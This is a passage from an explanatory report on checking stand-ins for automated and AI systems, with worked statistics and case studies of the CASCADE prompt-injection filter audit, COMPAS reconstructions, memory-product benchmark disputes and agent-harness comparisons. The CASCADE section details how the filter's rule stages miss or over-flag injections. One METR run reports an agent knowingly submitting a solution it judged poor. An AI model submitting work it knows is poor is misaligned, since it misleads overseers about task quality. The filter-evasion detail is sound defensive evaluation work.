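The log also shows when the two systems agree for different reasons. Her stand-in might refer a claim because its model scored it 0.7, while the shop refers the same claim because the customer has reached the account limit. Once the customer's old refunds drop out of the 90-day period, the shop will pay the claim but the stand-in will still refer it. *DFAH-Bench* measures a similar effect across repeated runs of one agent. Its decision agreement is the share of runs that end in the most common decision, and its path agreement is the share that follow the most common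 path. If three runs all escalate a case by different routes, decision agreement is 1 and path agreement is 1/3.

How closely the stand-in's output must match the real component's depends on the claim being tested. *Checking Leakage Witnesses versus Certifying Bounded Non-Leakage* (2026), a study of information leaks from language models, reports separately whether two runs produced the same text, the same yes/no label for that text and the same final decision. An evaluator studying refund decisions can ignore a difference in wording if the customer gets the same decision.

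If the log holds both the score and the threshold, a script can recompute each decision and compare it with the recorded one. Moon and colleagues required this check for detectors that take their threshold from a reference period, and excluded any record that failed it from their comparisons. *EnvOS* (2026), an evaluation of agents that operate computers, checks its own rules in a similar way. It lists each rule as registered beside the lines of code that implemented it, and a script recomputes from the logs the results those rules should have produced.

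The evaluator can also feed the same intermediate input to both versions of a single component, so that differences in earlier steps can't affect the result. Moon and colleagues did this with the faulty and corrected versions of the step that prepares Velox's inputs. They picked a window of test data before looking at any output, ran it through both versions, and got different outputs in 132 of 1,056 cases (12.5%).

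A handful of inputs is enough to reveal some faults. A research framework that reimplements several intrusion detectors, including ThreaTrace, had reversed ThreaTrace's decision rule. The original treats an item as harmless if the model confidently and correctly predicts its type, but the reimplementation raised an alarm in that case. In all fifteen runs that Moon and colleagues examined, it raised an alarm on every item it scored. Running ten items through both versions would probably have exposed the error.

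### Sorting the disagreements

A single rate hides what kind of mistake the stand-in makes, so the evaluator tabulates every pair of decisions. Her 300 random requests might come out like this:

| | Shop pays | Shop refers | Shop denies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stand-in pays | 196 | 7 | 0 |
| Stand-in refers | 4 | 62 | 0 |
| Stand-in denies | 1 | 0 | 30 |

The seven requests that the stand-in pays and the shop refers probably involve the missing account limit. The four that the stand-in refers and the shop pays suggest that her cheap model is stricter than the shop's. The remaining request may have come on day 60, which only one version counts as inside the window.

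Merging outcome categories can hide disagreements. If the evaluator recorded only whether each version denied the refund, 11 of the 12 disagreements would not be counted, and the disagreement rate would fall from 4% to 0.3%.

A disagreement also doesn't prove that the stand-in made an error, since the shop's assistant may be wrong or the policy may allow either answer. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) makes the same point about automatic bug fixes. Two fixes can give different outputs that are both permissible, or treat an input differently because the requirements don't cover it. The paper cites a study in which software finds discrepancies and people inspect them, labeling those nobody can settle "uncertain". The evaluator needs to know which answers are right if she wants to estimate the accuracy of the shop's assistant, but not to measure the disagreement rate.

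To find the cause of a disagreement, the evaluator can use a routine from *Chai* (2026), which looks for security faults by comparing cryptographic libraries. Chai first resubmits the same input. If the disagreement disappears, at least one library gives varying answers. Otherwise, Chai undoes its changes to the input one at a time, restoring any whose removal alters the outcome, until only the changes needed to produce the disagreement remain. The evaluator could remove details from a refund request in the same way. If the stand-in and the real component agree as soon as she deletes the customer's previous refund, she has found the cause.

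### Changing the order

Random variation and hidden state can both make a system give different answers to the same request. To separate them, the evaluator runs the whole set twice in the same order, resetting the assistant before each run. Differences between these two runs reflect randomness, or something she failed to reset. She then resets the assistant again and runs the set in a different order. If the third run differs from the first clearly more than the second did, the decisions depend on earlier requests.

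Repeating a few requests exactly at the beginning, middle and end of the set makes warm-up effects easier to see, because a system that is still calibrating itself may treat the first copy differently from the later ones. The refund assistant would also treat copies differently if they came from the same customer, since each payment uses up part of the account limit. The copies should therefore come from separate invented customers with identical histories.

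A test of whether input order affects a model's outputs has to keep everything else the same. In *Checking Leakage Witnesses versus Certifying Bounded Non-Leakage*, one model's reverse-order run produced the same outputs as its forward run, but the two runs used different computers. If the outputs had differed, it would have been unclear whether the order or the computer was responsible.

Order dependence can be intentional, as with the shop's account limit, which is meant to depend on earlier refunds. In such systems, a shuffled test helps detect the state, but evaluators should estimate the disagreement rate from requests in their natural order.

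### How many inputs are enough

If the true disagreement rate is d and the inputs are independent, the chance of seeing no disagreement in n inputs is (1 − d)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for d gives a 95% upper limit:

d = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

If the stand-in and the real component agree on all of 300 random inputs, the 95% upper confidence limit on their disagreement rate is about 1%. To lower that limit to 0.1%, the evaluator needs 3,000 inputs with no disagreements. Even a small disagreement rate adds up over the steps of an agent's run, so agreement on 300 steps is weak evidence that the two will match throughout a long task.

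The upper limit on the disagreement rate must be calculated separately for each group of requests. If 4% of requests are fraudulent, a random sample of 300 contains about 12 of them. Even if the stand-in and the real component agree on all 12, their disagreement rate on fraudulent requests could still be as high as about 22%. Lowering that limit to 1% takes about 300 fraudulent requests, or a random sample of about 7,500. It is easier to draw the fraudulent requests from the shop's records of known fraud and report them as a separate group.

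When there are some disagreements, the evaluator can use the Wilson interval, which works better for small proportions than the usual plus-or-minus formula. For an observed rate p in n inputs, with z = 1.96 for 95% confidence, its ends are:

(p + z²/2n ± z √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

Twelve disagreements in 300 requests give an observed rate of 4%, with a confidence interval from about 2.3% to 6.9%. On those 300 requests, the two accuracies differ by at most 4 points. For the shop's traffic as a whole, she should allow for a difference of nearly 7 points.

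Using the same inputs for both versions also makes the accuracy comparison more precise. If she tested them on separate samples of 300 and each was 90% accurate, the margin of error on the difference would be about 4.8 percentage points. On a shared sample of 300 with 4% disagreement, it is about 2.3 points, because the 288 requests on which the versions agree contribute nothing to the difference.

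Once experienced staff have decided which version was right in each disagreement, she can check whether one is more accurate overall. Suppose the shop's assistant was right in 10 of the 12 and the stand-in in two. If each version were equally likely to be right whenever they disagreed, a split at least that uneven would occur about 4% of the time, so the shop's assistant is probably more accurate. A split of nine to three or more uneven would occur about 15% of the time, so a nine-to-three result would be only weak evidence that one version is better.

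All of these formulas assume that the inputs are independent, but test sets often contain many near-copies. Ten rewordings of one complaint carry much less information than ten different complaints.

### An accidental stand-in

CASCADE, the prompt-injection filter that its makers audited, had an unplanned stand-in. The filter screens text that passes between a language model and its tools. It uses rules to detect known patterns, compares the text's meaning with a collection of reference texts, and can send doubtful cases to a local language model for review. Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş tested it on 5,000 records, 3,479 labeled malicious and 1,521 labeled benign.

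Their first preprint wrongly reported a recall (the share of malicious records flagged) of 61.05% and a false-positive rate (the share of benign records flagged) of about 6% for the complete system. They ran the same code on the same records again and traced these figures to the rule engine. They then compared verdicts record by record and found the separate rule module inside the pipeline, which the configuration names, documentation and summary statistics had not revealed.

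| | Records flagged | Recall | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standalone rule engine | 2,216 | 61.05% | 6.05% |
| Rule module inside the pipeline | 3,707 | 83.53% | 52.66% |
| Pipeline without the language model | 3,475 | 94.77% | 11.70% |

In the last row, a record counts as flagged if the pipeline blocks it or refers it to a person. By that measure, the system caught more attacks and raised more false alarms than the preprint reported.

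One rule component flagged 1,491 more of the 5,000 records than the other, so they disagreed on at least 1,491 records, or about 30%. Their accuracies, calculated from the published counts, were still close, at 71.1% and 72.5%. The module inside the pipeline caught more attacks but also raised more false alarms, and the two effects almost cancelled out. Comparing only accuracy would have made the engine look like a good copy.

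Mistaking the standalone engine for the pipeline's first stage also changes the explanation of how the filter works. The later stages mainly remove false alarms raised by the actual first stage, the rule module. They cut its false-positive rate from 52.66% to 11.70% and raise recall by about 11 points. Compared with the standalone engine, they would appear to raise recall by almost 34 points and nearly double the false positives.

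### How the test records hid the difference

About two thirds of the records (3,281) are texts inside one of five fixed wrappers that imitate messages about a tool call. Almost all of those texts also appear in the set without a wrapper. On the 1,719 records without wrappers, the standalone engine flagged 465 and the rule module flagged 483, so an evaluator who compared only these totals would have seen little difference. On the 747 benign texts in wrappers, the engine flagged 43 and the rule module flagged all 747.

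The wrappers also reveal the answers, because four of them appear only around malicious texts and the fifth only around benign ones. Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş found that a toy rule that flags any record beginning with one of those four, and checks nothing else, was 81.10% accurate, ten percentage points better than the rule engine with its 93 patterns.

That toy rule also shows how much a disagreement rate depends on the inputs. According to the published counts, it disagrees with the version of the pipeline that has no language model on 75 of the 3,281 wrapped records, or 2.3%, when both blocking and referral count as flags. The rate is 56% on the records without wrappers, where the toy rule never flags anything. An evaluator who sampled only wrapped records could have mistaken a rule that ignores the actual message for a close copy of the filter.

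Because many records share a source text, the 5,000 contain at most 1,286 independent groups. If two versions had agreed on all 5,000 records, the 3/n formula would suggest an upper limit of 0.06% on their disagreement rate. Using the number of groups as n raises that limit to about 0.2%.

### Denials that came from somewhere else

CASCADE's published rule blocks a request when the request's score reaches a block threshold. Without the language model, the pipeline blocked 51 of the 5,000 requests. The published rule accounts for 24 of these blocks, all within the first 48 requests, and it blocked none of the remaining 4,952. The code contains a warm-up period for the score-calibration component, which fits this pattern, but the logs don't include the thresholds it supplied.

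A tester who stopped after 48 requests would have concluded that the rule blocks half of the requests it receives. Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş could detect the effect because the released records keep their position in the run and 2,471 of them happen to have at least one exact duplicate, so identical texts had arrived both early and late.

The other 27 denials came from a check on the output of the system that the filter protects. The test had no such output, so the pipeline passed the check a copy of the input instead. The check searches the first 100 characters for words such as "password", and it caused all 23 of the pipeline's blocks on benign records. The benign wrapper is 96 characters long, so the check could block a benign text that stood alone but covered almost none of the same text inside the wrapper. These denials are not evidence of how the check would treat real output.

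The filter refers a request to a person when its score is above the review threshold. The released code contains four candidate values for this threshold, and the deployment files selected one that had not been in force. The real value could still be recovered from the released scores, because the software lowers certain scores to exactly 0.05 or 0.02 below the threshold. In those data, 158 records score exactly 0.31 and 88 score exactly 0.34. Both clusters point to a threshold of 0.36, and there are no clusters at the scores that thresholds of 0.37, 0.42 or 0.54 would have produced.

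The same method fails for the block threshold because the filter compares the threshold with a combined score from several stages, and the released records contain only one of the component scores. Evaluators should therefore log the score used in the decision, which is also on the audit's reporting checklist.

### One run, two false-positive rates

Most published detectors give only a yes-or-no result, so anyone comparing CASCADE with them has to decide whether a referral counts as a positive. If it does, the pipeline without the language model flags 178 of the 1,521 benign records, a false-positive rate of 11.70%. If only a denial counts, it flags 23, or 1.51%.

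The lower false-positive rate comes with very low recall. Counting only denials, the pipeline blocks 28 of the 3,479 malicious records, or 0.80%. It also sends 68.5% of all traffic to a person, which neither false-positive rate reflects. The researchers didn't measure how long people would take to review those requests or how often they would judge them correctly.

The choice of categories can completely hide a disagreement between pipelines. After the language model reviewed 1,628 requests, 1,492 changed from referral to denial. The pipelines with and without the model disagree on 29.8% of the 5,000 records if the three outcomes are kept separate, but on none if referrals and denials both count as flags. The model raised the share of benign requests blocked outright from 1.51% to 4.73% and cut the share of traffic referred to a person to 38.6%.

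The model also classified 90 of the requests as harmless, of which 57 were actually benign and 33 malicious, but a setting in the policy stage stopped all of them from going through. An evaluator who looked only at final decisions might have wrongly concluded that the model never clears anything. The model also gave different verdicts on identical texts in 23 of 360 groups, so even a perfect copy of the pipeline would sometimes produce different results from the original.

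### What the audit leaves open

CASCADE is one research system, so its audit can't show how common such mismatches are in commercial products. Its makers did the audit themselves, on the same records they had used to develop the system and tune its thresholds, so the filter would probably do worse on new text. On the 1,255 distinct texts without wrappers, recall falls to 85.84% and the false-positive rate rises to 21.13%. Some labels are also wrong. Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş read eight of the supposed false positives and found that one was an explicit request for software to hijack a vehicle's controls.

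The disagreement between the two rule components doesn't depend on any of this, because they gave different answers to at least 1,491 identical inputs, whatever the right answers were. The causes are less certain. The pair inferred the mismatch from the released records and excerpts of code without tracing it through the whole program, and haven't yet rerun the pipeline in a random order or with its state reset. It is also unclear whether the block rule was meant to behave as it did in the first 48 requests or as it did afterwards.

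## Reconstructions of closed products by outsiders

Many outsiders can't compare a stand-in with the real component input by input because they don't have access to the component. They have only the product's documentation, some public data and whatever outputs they can observe. They can still build a stand-in, but they usually can't confirm that it works as the product does, and the vendor may be the only party able to correct it. Researchers have had this problem with COMPAS, a score for the risk of reoffending, and with Zep, a memory product for AI agents.

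### A two-input model as accurate as COMPAS

COMPAS scores a defendant's risk of general reoffending and of violent reoffending, each from 1 to 10. Its owner, Northpointe, which trades as equivant, keeps the calculation secret. But the news organisation ProPublica published scores and criminal records for defendants in Broward County, Florida, so researchers can check the scores against what the defendants later did.

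Dressel and Farid (2018), in *The accuracy, fairness, and limits of predicting recidivism*, found that COMPAS predicted recidivism no more accurately or fairly than people with little or no expertise in criminal justice. They also found that a linear formula using only age and number of previous convictions did about as well as COMPAS. A Chicago Booth summary gives accuracies of roughly 65% for COMPAS and 62% for the people, with the formula slightly ahead of COMPAS. A replication on the same data, *The limits of human predictions of recidivism*, reports 64% for people, 65% for COMPAS and 68% for the researchers' own statistical model.

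These results support the claim that a court could replace COMPAS with a much simpler formula and lose little accuracy. They don't show that COMPAS works like that formula, since two rules that are each 65% accurate could give different predictions for up to 70% of defendants. A defendant therefore can't use the two-input formula to find out why COMPAS gave him a score of 8.

equivant's *Official Response to Science Advances* disputes Dressel and Farid's description of COMPAS as using 137 inputs. According to equivant, the risk score uses only six, and most of the 137 questionnaire items assess a person's needs. The company also suspects that the researchers developed and tested their formula on the same sample, which would inflate its accuracy. It takes the nearly equal accuracy of the formula and COMPAS as further confirmation that COMPAS predicts well. That reading is compatible with Dressel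 and Farid's, since a tool can meet the industry's usual standard and still do no better than a formula with two inputs.

The news site Motherboard asked equivant for more details, but the company declined, according to a copy of the article in the AI Incident Database. Researchers later counted up to 26 questionnaire items behind the violence score. Equivant's count of six inputs and the researchers' count of 26 items may both be correct if the company counts a group of related items as one input. So an outsider may need the vendor's help even to find out how many inputs a product has.

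### Recovering part of the COMPAS formula

Rudin, Wang and Coker (2018) attempted an actual reconstruction in *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction*. They started from Northpointe's guide for practitioners, which gives the violence score as a weighted sum of five terms. Two are the defendant's age and age at first arrest, both with negative weights. The other three are subscales that summarise answers about violence, education and work, and noncompliance. Northpointe converts this raw score to the 1–10 scale by reference to a local population, so even someone with the exact formula would need that reference population to reproduce a defendant's final score.

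The researchers added county probation records to ProPublica's data, but still lacked many inputs. They had eight of the nine items on violence and three of the five on noncompliance, but none of the 12 on education and work. For the general score, they had all four items on criminal involvement and none of the ten on substance abuse.

An outsider could fit a model to predict COMPAS scores from the inputs she has. It might predict them well, but missing inputs would make it an unreliable guide to how COMPAS calculates them. Suppose younger defendants are more often out of work and COMPAS adds points for unemployment. In a model fitted without employment data, those points would appear to be an effect of youth. Rudin and colleagues criticise earlier reconstructions for this reason.

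They looked instead at the lowest score at each age. On their reading of the guide, every input except the two ages can only raise the score, so a person with no criminal history before the current arrest and no other risk factors should have the lowest possible score for their age. If the guide's formula were right, these lowest scores would fall on a straight line when plotted against age.

The researchers fitted one curve to the raw violence scores of 92 people and another to the general scores of 100. They estimated that each extra year of age lowers the violence score by 0.205 up to about age 22, but by only 0.025 after about 48. For the general score, the effect shrinks from 0.056 a year before about 33 to 0.021 after 50.

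The method works without the missing inputs only if, for most ages, the data include someone with minimal risk. Rudin and colleagues could check this fully for criminal involvement and partly for violence and noncompliance, but not at all for education and work or substance abuse. They acknowledge that only COMPAS's designers could verify the result.

Their reconstruction was also far from complete. After they subtracted the effect of age, the criminal history records predicted surprisingly little of what remained. This might be because the records contained errors, the county calculated the inputs differently, or COMPAS depended heavily on the survey answers the researchers lacked. Some people with long criminal histories had the lowest possible violence score, which should be impossible under the researchers' model unless someone had entered the inputs wrongly or left them out. The researchers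 couldn't rerun those cases without access to the calculation, so they couldn't tell whether the fault lay in their model, the product or the data.

A wrong guess about one part of a formula can also distort conclusions about another. ProPublica concluded that being Black raised a defendant's COMPAS score even after accounting for factors like age and criminal history. Its analysis assumed that age had a linear effect. Black defendants in the data tended to be younger than white defendants, so a wrong age curve could make race seem to matter more than it did. After Rudin and colleagues subtracted their own age curve, adding race barely improved their predictions. In one type of model, it reduced the typical error in the general score from 0.533 to 0.524.

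Outside researchers concluded that COMPAS probably depends at most weakly on race once age and criminal history are known, but this is still a hypothesis. Models fitted the data almost equally well with and without race, so race isn't needed to explain the data but can't be ruled out as part of the formula.

*Broader Issues Surrounding Model Transparency in Criminal Justice Risk Scoring* (Rudin, Wang and Coker, 2020) quotes Northpointe's reply to the published article. The company called the formula in its guide a "clearly informal description" and said transformations of the variables were beyond the guide's scope. The researchers took this as a sign that COMPAS may transform age nonlinearly, though Northpointe didn't confirm their curve.

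Northpointe also pointed out that COMPAS counts arrests, whereas the researchers had counted charges. When the researchers redid the analysis with arrests, the relationship with criminal history became somewhat clearer. The flexible machine-learning models they had tried earlier could not make up for using charges instead of arrests.

### How Mem0 set up Zep

A reconstruction can go wrong even when the product itself is available. Memory products for AI agents extract facts from past conversations, store them, and retrieve the relevant ones when a user asks something. In *Mem0*, Chhikara, Khant and colleagues (2025) compared their product of the same name with rivals including Zep on LoCoMo, a benchmark of ten long conversations with about 200 questions each. A language model judged whether each answer was correct.

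The Mem0 team ran Zep's real hosted platform, so Zep's software selected what to store and retrieve, but the team wrote the code that fed in the conversations and sent the searches. In this set-up, Zep scored 65.99%, Mem0 66.88%, and a version of Mem0 that also stores a graph of relationships 68.44%.

Zep's *Lies, Damn Lies, & Statistics* lists three alleged mistakes in how the Mem0 team ran Zep. Zep's software was designed for one user talking to an assistant, but the team gave both speakers the user role, so Zep may have treated them as one person whose identity kept changing. The team also added the date to each message's text instead of using Zep's field for it. Finally, the team ran searches one after another instead of in parallel, which would make Zep look slower but shouldn't change its answers.

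Zep reported 75.14% with its own set-up, about nine points more than the Mem0 team had measured for it. The better version of Mem0 had led Zep by only 2.5 points, so if Zep's figure is right, the choice of set-up reversed the ranking. Zep reported only one score for the corrected version, so we can't tell how much each alleged mistake lowered the original result.

Zep's figures needed correcting too. The company acknowledges on its page that it miscalculated the score in an earlier version. Hebb Mind's *LoCoMo*, a page by another maker of memory software, gives the original claim as 84% and reports that it was reduced to 58.44% in a public thread on Zep's code repository. Mem0's co-founder had started the thread with an objection about the benchmark's adversarial questions, which have no answer in the conversation and which the Mem0 team had excluded.

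### Scores that don't settle the dispute

Other companies have since published their own comparisons. *Memori* (2026), from Memori Labs, which sells a third memory product, also excludes the adversarial questions to keep its results comparable. By 2026, Mem0 claimed 91.6% for its own product and listed Zep at 80.32%, while Zep claimed 94.7% for its own product in *Agent memory built for production*.

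| Source of the scores | Zep (%) | Mem0 (%) | Whole conversation, no memory product (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chhikara and colleagues | 65.99 | 66.88, or 68.44 with the graph | 72.90 |
| Zep, corrected reply | 75.14 | Not rerun | Not rerun |
| Memori Labs | 79.09 | 62.47 | 87.52 |
| Mem0, 2026 | 80.32 | 91.6 | – |
| Zep, 2026 | 94.7 | 91.6 | – |

Every row comes from a company that sells memory software, and both products may have changed between 2025 and 2026. Zep's 2026 comparison lists the same score for Mem0 that Mem0 had published, so Zep may have copied it instead of running the product.

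The last column is a useful control because it involves no memory product. The model receives the whole conversation with each question. Memori Labs' figure in this column is nearly 15 points higher than the Mem0 team's, which can only come from the rest of the evaluation, such as the answering model, the prompts or the judge. Scores from the two tables are therefore not comparable.

Measuring each product against the control in its own table removes some of this difference. Zep scores below the control by a similar amount in both sets of results, about 7 points in the Mem0 team's and 8 in Memori Labs'. Mem0 without the graph scores 6 points below the control in its own team's results but 25 below in Memori Labs'. Either Memori Labs set Mem0 up badly or Mem0 does worse under other conditions, and we can't tell which from the scores.

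The scores on questions about dates and times offer some support for Zep's complaint. In the Mem0 team's results, Zep scored 49.31% on these questions and Mem0 scored 55.51%. In Memori Labs' results, Zep scored 83.33% and Mem0 scored 66.47%. Mishandled timestamps would produce that pattern, but so might a different answering model.

The benchmark also adds uncertainty. *We audited LoCoMo*, by Penfield Labs, found that 6.4% of the answer key was wrong and that the judge accepted up to 63% of intentionally wrong answers. The Mem0 team had prompted the judging model to be generous and accept any answer that touched on the same topic as the correct one. Penfield Labs also points out that companies use their own prompts, and sometimes different models, but compare the scores as if they had used the same method.

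### A substitute for ChatGPT's memory

The Mem0 team departed much further from the product when it tested the memory feature in OpenAI's ChatGPT. Outsiders could not search that memory through an API, so the team pasted whole conversations into ChatGPT and asked it to save memories about both speakers. The team then gave a model all the memories saved from a conversation along with each question about it.

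The model saw every memory, not only those that a search would have found, which the team considered generous to OpenAI. The score was 52.90% overall and 21.71% on questions about time. The team attributed the second score mainly to missing dates in the saved memories, although its prompt had asked for dates.

This set-up tests what ChatGPT saves when someone asks it to take notes on a conversation between two other people. It doesn't test how ChatGPT selects memories in ordinary use, because the Mem0 team replaced that step with its own retrieval rule. The 52.90% labelled "OpenAI" in the results table is therefore a score for ChatGPT's note-taking combined with that rule.

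### Querying the product itself

An outsider who only wants to know how accurate a product is may not need a stand-in. She can score the product's own outputs, as Dressel and Farid did for COMPAS. *Validation of the COMPAS at the Bernalillo County Metropolitan Detention Center* does the same for COMPAS as used in one jail, and recommends repeating such checks because institutions and their populations change.

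An evaluator who does need a stand-in, for instance to explain individual decisions, can estimate how often it disagrees with the product from even a modest sample of live queries. She can also choose queries that distinguish between competing guesses about the product's rule. If she suspects that the refund shop limits refunds per account, she could get the shop's permission to send the same $42 claim from several invented customers who differ only in their earlier refunds.

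Results can also depend on how soon a product is queried after data is added. Chhikara and colleagues found that Zep often failed to answer correctly just after they had added memories, but did considerably better when they repeated the same searches several hours later. They suspected that Zep was still processing the conversations in the background. Testing immediately shows how the product performs at that point, but gives little information about how it would perform for a user who returns the next day. Evaluators should record the delay and match it to the use they want to describe.

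Customers sometimes have access that outsiders lack. Northpointe told Rudin and colleagues that every agency using its tools can see all the risk variables and the scoring logic. If so, a county could run the comparison that the researchers couldn't and publish the disagreement rate without revealing the formula.

### Asking the vendor, publishing the set-up and reporting a range

In both disputes, the vendor's most useful corrections came after publication. Northpointe could have mentioned arrests, and Zep could have mentioned its date field, if the researchers had shown them the set-up in advance. A list of inputs, settings and a few sample runs would probably have been enough, and the vendor doesn't need to see the final scores.

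But a vendor has an interest in the result, so it has more reason to point out a mistake that lowers its score than one that raises it. Its corrections can also contain errors, as Zep's first one did. The evaluator should therefore test each correction separately, keep the results from before and after, and report any objection she does not act on.

Publishing the data, code and settings lets people other than the vendor find mistakes. Rudin and colleagues could find the problem in ProPublica's analysis only because ProPublica had released its data and code. Vendors can help by publishing a recommended set-up. Zep now offers an evaluation harness, and warns that it runs one search per question, so it doesn't show how well an agent that searches repeatedly would do.

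A published set-up can still be wrong for another purpose. The AI company Writer used memory products in a study of sycophancy, models' tendency to agree with users too readily, and reported that the products could make sycophancy up to 25 times worse. Zep objected that Writer had used set-ups intended for LoCoMo, in which retrieved memories replace the live conversation and the prompt restricts the model to answering from them. Zep is again an interested party, but readers can check its objection against the prompt.

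An evaluator who can't find out which settings are right can test several and report the range. Rudin and colleagues describe how Fisher and others did this for COMPAS, considering all the models that imitate it closely and finding those that depend most and least on race. *Shapley variable importance cloud for interpretable machine learning* takes a similar approach to predicting reoffending itself, fitting 350 nearly optimal models to the Broward County data to see how much each input matters across them.

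For Zep, an evaluator could run all eight combinations of two ways of assigning speaker roles, two ways of passing dates and two waiting times. If Zep's scores ranged from 66% to 75% and a rival's from 65% to 69%, she could report both ranges but couldn't name a winner. Settings that the documentation clearly rules out don't belong in the range. If the documentation doesn't specify a setting, some customers will choose the worse option, and their results are part of how the product performs.

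## Experiments that run one model in a generic harness and in the product's own

Outsiders can't inspect COMPAS, but they can install Claude Code or OpenAI's coding agent Codex and run a model in the product's own harness. Many evaluators still use a generic harness, and several teams have run the same model in both to see how much the choice matters. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI models can do, found no clear difference, while other comparisons found gaps of about 10 to 37 points. Studies that separate the possible causes explain much of this disagreement.

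### What a generic loop replaces

ReAct, the simplest common harness, runs the model in a loop. The harness sends the model the task and a list of tools. The model reasons about the next step and names an action, such as running a command. The harness carries out the action, adds the result to the conversation and calls the model again. The run ends when the model submits an answer or reaches a limit.

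A product's harness controls how much of the conversation the model still sees, which tools it can use, and when it retries or stops. A generic loop may handle these differently. Suppose an evaluator runs the refund shop's exact model in a ReAct loop. The shop's harness might summarise a long exchange with a customer, while hers drops the oldest messages, including the one with the receipt. If a payment request times out, her harness might repeat it and pay twice because it doesn't first check whether the money went through, as the shop's might. Her harness might also stop after 30 steps without a decision in a case that the shop's would pass to staff. Her harness is therefore a stand-in, even though she uses the shop's own model.

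METR also uses a more elaborate generic harness called Triframe, which prompts the model in three roles before every action. An adviser suggests a strategy, several actors propose possible actions, and several raters compare the proposals. Triframe then carries out the highest-rated action.

Codex is closer to ReAct in that it takes one action after another, but it has a more sophisticated tool for editing files. Claude Code also runs a simple main loop, but its main agent can start subagents to search the code or plan the next steps. Both products give the model much longer instructions than METR's harnesses do, including advice to keep a to-do list on long tasks. Each company has also tuned its product for its own models.

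### METR's test of February 2026

METR measures a model's *time horizon*, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. Sceptics suspected that METR's harnesses made this figure too low, since Anthropic and OpenAI had put so much work into their own harnesses. METR already had results for Claude Opus 4.5 in ReAct and GPT-5 in Triframe, and it added runs of Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and GPT-5 in Codex.

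METR estimated the uncertainty with a bootstrap, which redraws the results at random many times, allowing repeats, and recalculates the time horizon for each draw. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the draws, almost exactly half. Codex beat Triframe in 14.5%, so Triframe may have been slightly better. Neither difference was statistically significant.

METR looked for technical faults only on tasks where a product did much worse than METR's own harness. It found that the scoring code had rejected some correct answers because of stray spaces or line breaks, and it rescored those runs. These corrections could only help the products, but they still didn't pull ahead. METR also worried that the 8 million tokens (the chunks of text a model reads and writes) it had allowed Opus 4.5 were too few for Claude Code, but a second measurement with 32 million barely changed the time horizon.

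Other features of the comparison favoured METR's harnesses. In preliminary measurements, Opus 4.5 did better in ReAct and GPT-5 did better in Triframe, so METR compared each product with the stronger harness for its model. METR also tested GPT-5 instead of GPT-5-Codex, which may be much better at using Codex. METR doubted that switching to GPT-5-Codex would more than double the time horizon, but a smaller gain would still matter to a customer.

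The products in the test also differed a little from those that users install. METR ran them through wrappers that gave the agent its remaining token count and retried requests that timed out. More importantly, people mostly use these products interactively, while METR's agents worked alone. GPT-5 in Codex ended many runs by offering further help, even though there was no user. In one run, Opus 4.5 in Claude Code reached the last step of its plan, noticed that its solution was poor and submitted it anyway. A person watching might have told it to start again.

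METR concluded that the choice of harness made no huge difference for these two models. Its earlier trials with other Anthropic and OpenAI models had shown no major improvements either. The result is good evidence that METR's generic harnesses don't badly understate what these models can do alone on METR's tasks, but we can't infer much from it about how well Claude Code works with a person in charge.

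### Large gaps for the same model

In each row of this table, the model stays the same and the harness changes.

| Benchmark and model | Lower score | Higher score |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 | 45.9% (standard harness) | 55.4% (Claude Code) |
| SWE-Bench Mobile, Claude Opus 4.5 | 2% (OpenCode) | 12% (Cursor) |
| Terminal-Bench, Claude Opus 4.6 | 58.0% (Claude Code) | 79.8% (ForgeCode) |
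| ARC-AGI-3 public games, GPT-5.6 Sol | 13.3% (official harness) | 38.3% (two production settings added) |
| ARC-AGI-3 semi-private games, GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% (Standard harness) | 99.9% (Provider Adapter harness) |

Zhang, Xu and colleagues cite the SWE-bench Pro figures second-hand from a leaderboard published by Morph. Six leading models there scored between 41.0% and 45.9% in the standard harness, so moving one model to Claude Code changed its score by about twice the gap between the highest and lowest of the six.

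*SWE-Bench Mobile* (Tian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gave coding agents 50 feature requests from the makers of Xiaohongshu, a Chinese social media app. Opus 4.5 completed one of them in OpenCode, an open-source agent, and six in Cursor, a commercial code editor. The gap is large in relative terms but amounts to only five tasks. The tests checked the text of each proposed change for signs of the necessary edits, without running the app. Gertler and colleagues add that the two harnesses didn't have equal computing resources.

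The Terminal-Bench scores suggest that a vendor's own product doesn't always get the most out of its model. *Position* (Gorinova, Shaposhnikov and colleagues, 2026) lists nine leaderboard entries for Opus 4.6 on this benchmark of command-line tasks. Claude Code, which comes from the same company as the model, is last. Terminus 2, the harness that Terminal-Bench's developers entered, scored higher, at 62.9%.

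ARC-AGI-3 consists of unfamiliar puzzle games whose rules the player must work out. Its score compares the model's play with a human baseline, so 62.7% doesn't mean the model solved 62.7% of the games. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the Standard harness carries forward only the notes the model chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter harness preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and uses compaction, which summarises a conversation when it gets too long.

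The difference in effort settings doesn't explain the gap between Astra's two headline scores. At maximum effort, Astra scored 62.7% in the Standard harness and 98.6% in the Provider Adapter. It scored higher in the Provider Adapter at all six settings, by 36 to 81 points. The harness also changes how much reasoning appears to help. Across the settings, Astra's scores ranged from 17.5% to 62.7% in the Standard harness, but only from 96.7% to 99.9% in the Provider Adapter.

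OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had already described the likely cause for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the conversation exceeded 175,000 characters. OpenAI kept the reasoning and used compaction instead of dropping messages, as it does in ChatGPT and Codex. The score on the public games nearly tripled, and the model produced about a sixth as much output.

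OpenAI is an interested party, but ARC Prize's later tests of Astra support its explanation. Neither experiment ran ChatGPT or Codex itself. The Provider Adapter is a closer stand-in for those products than the Standard harness because it copies context features that OpenAI designed for its models.

### How much an unchanged harness varies

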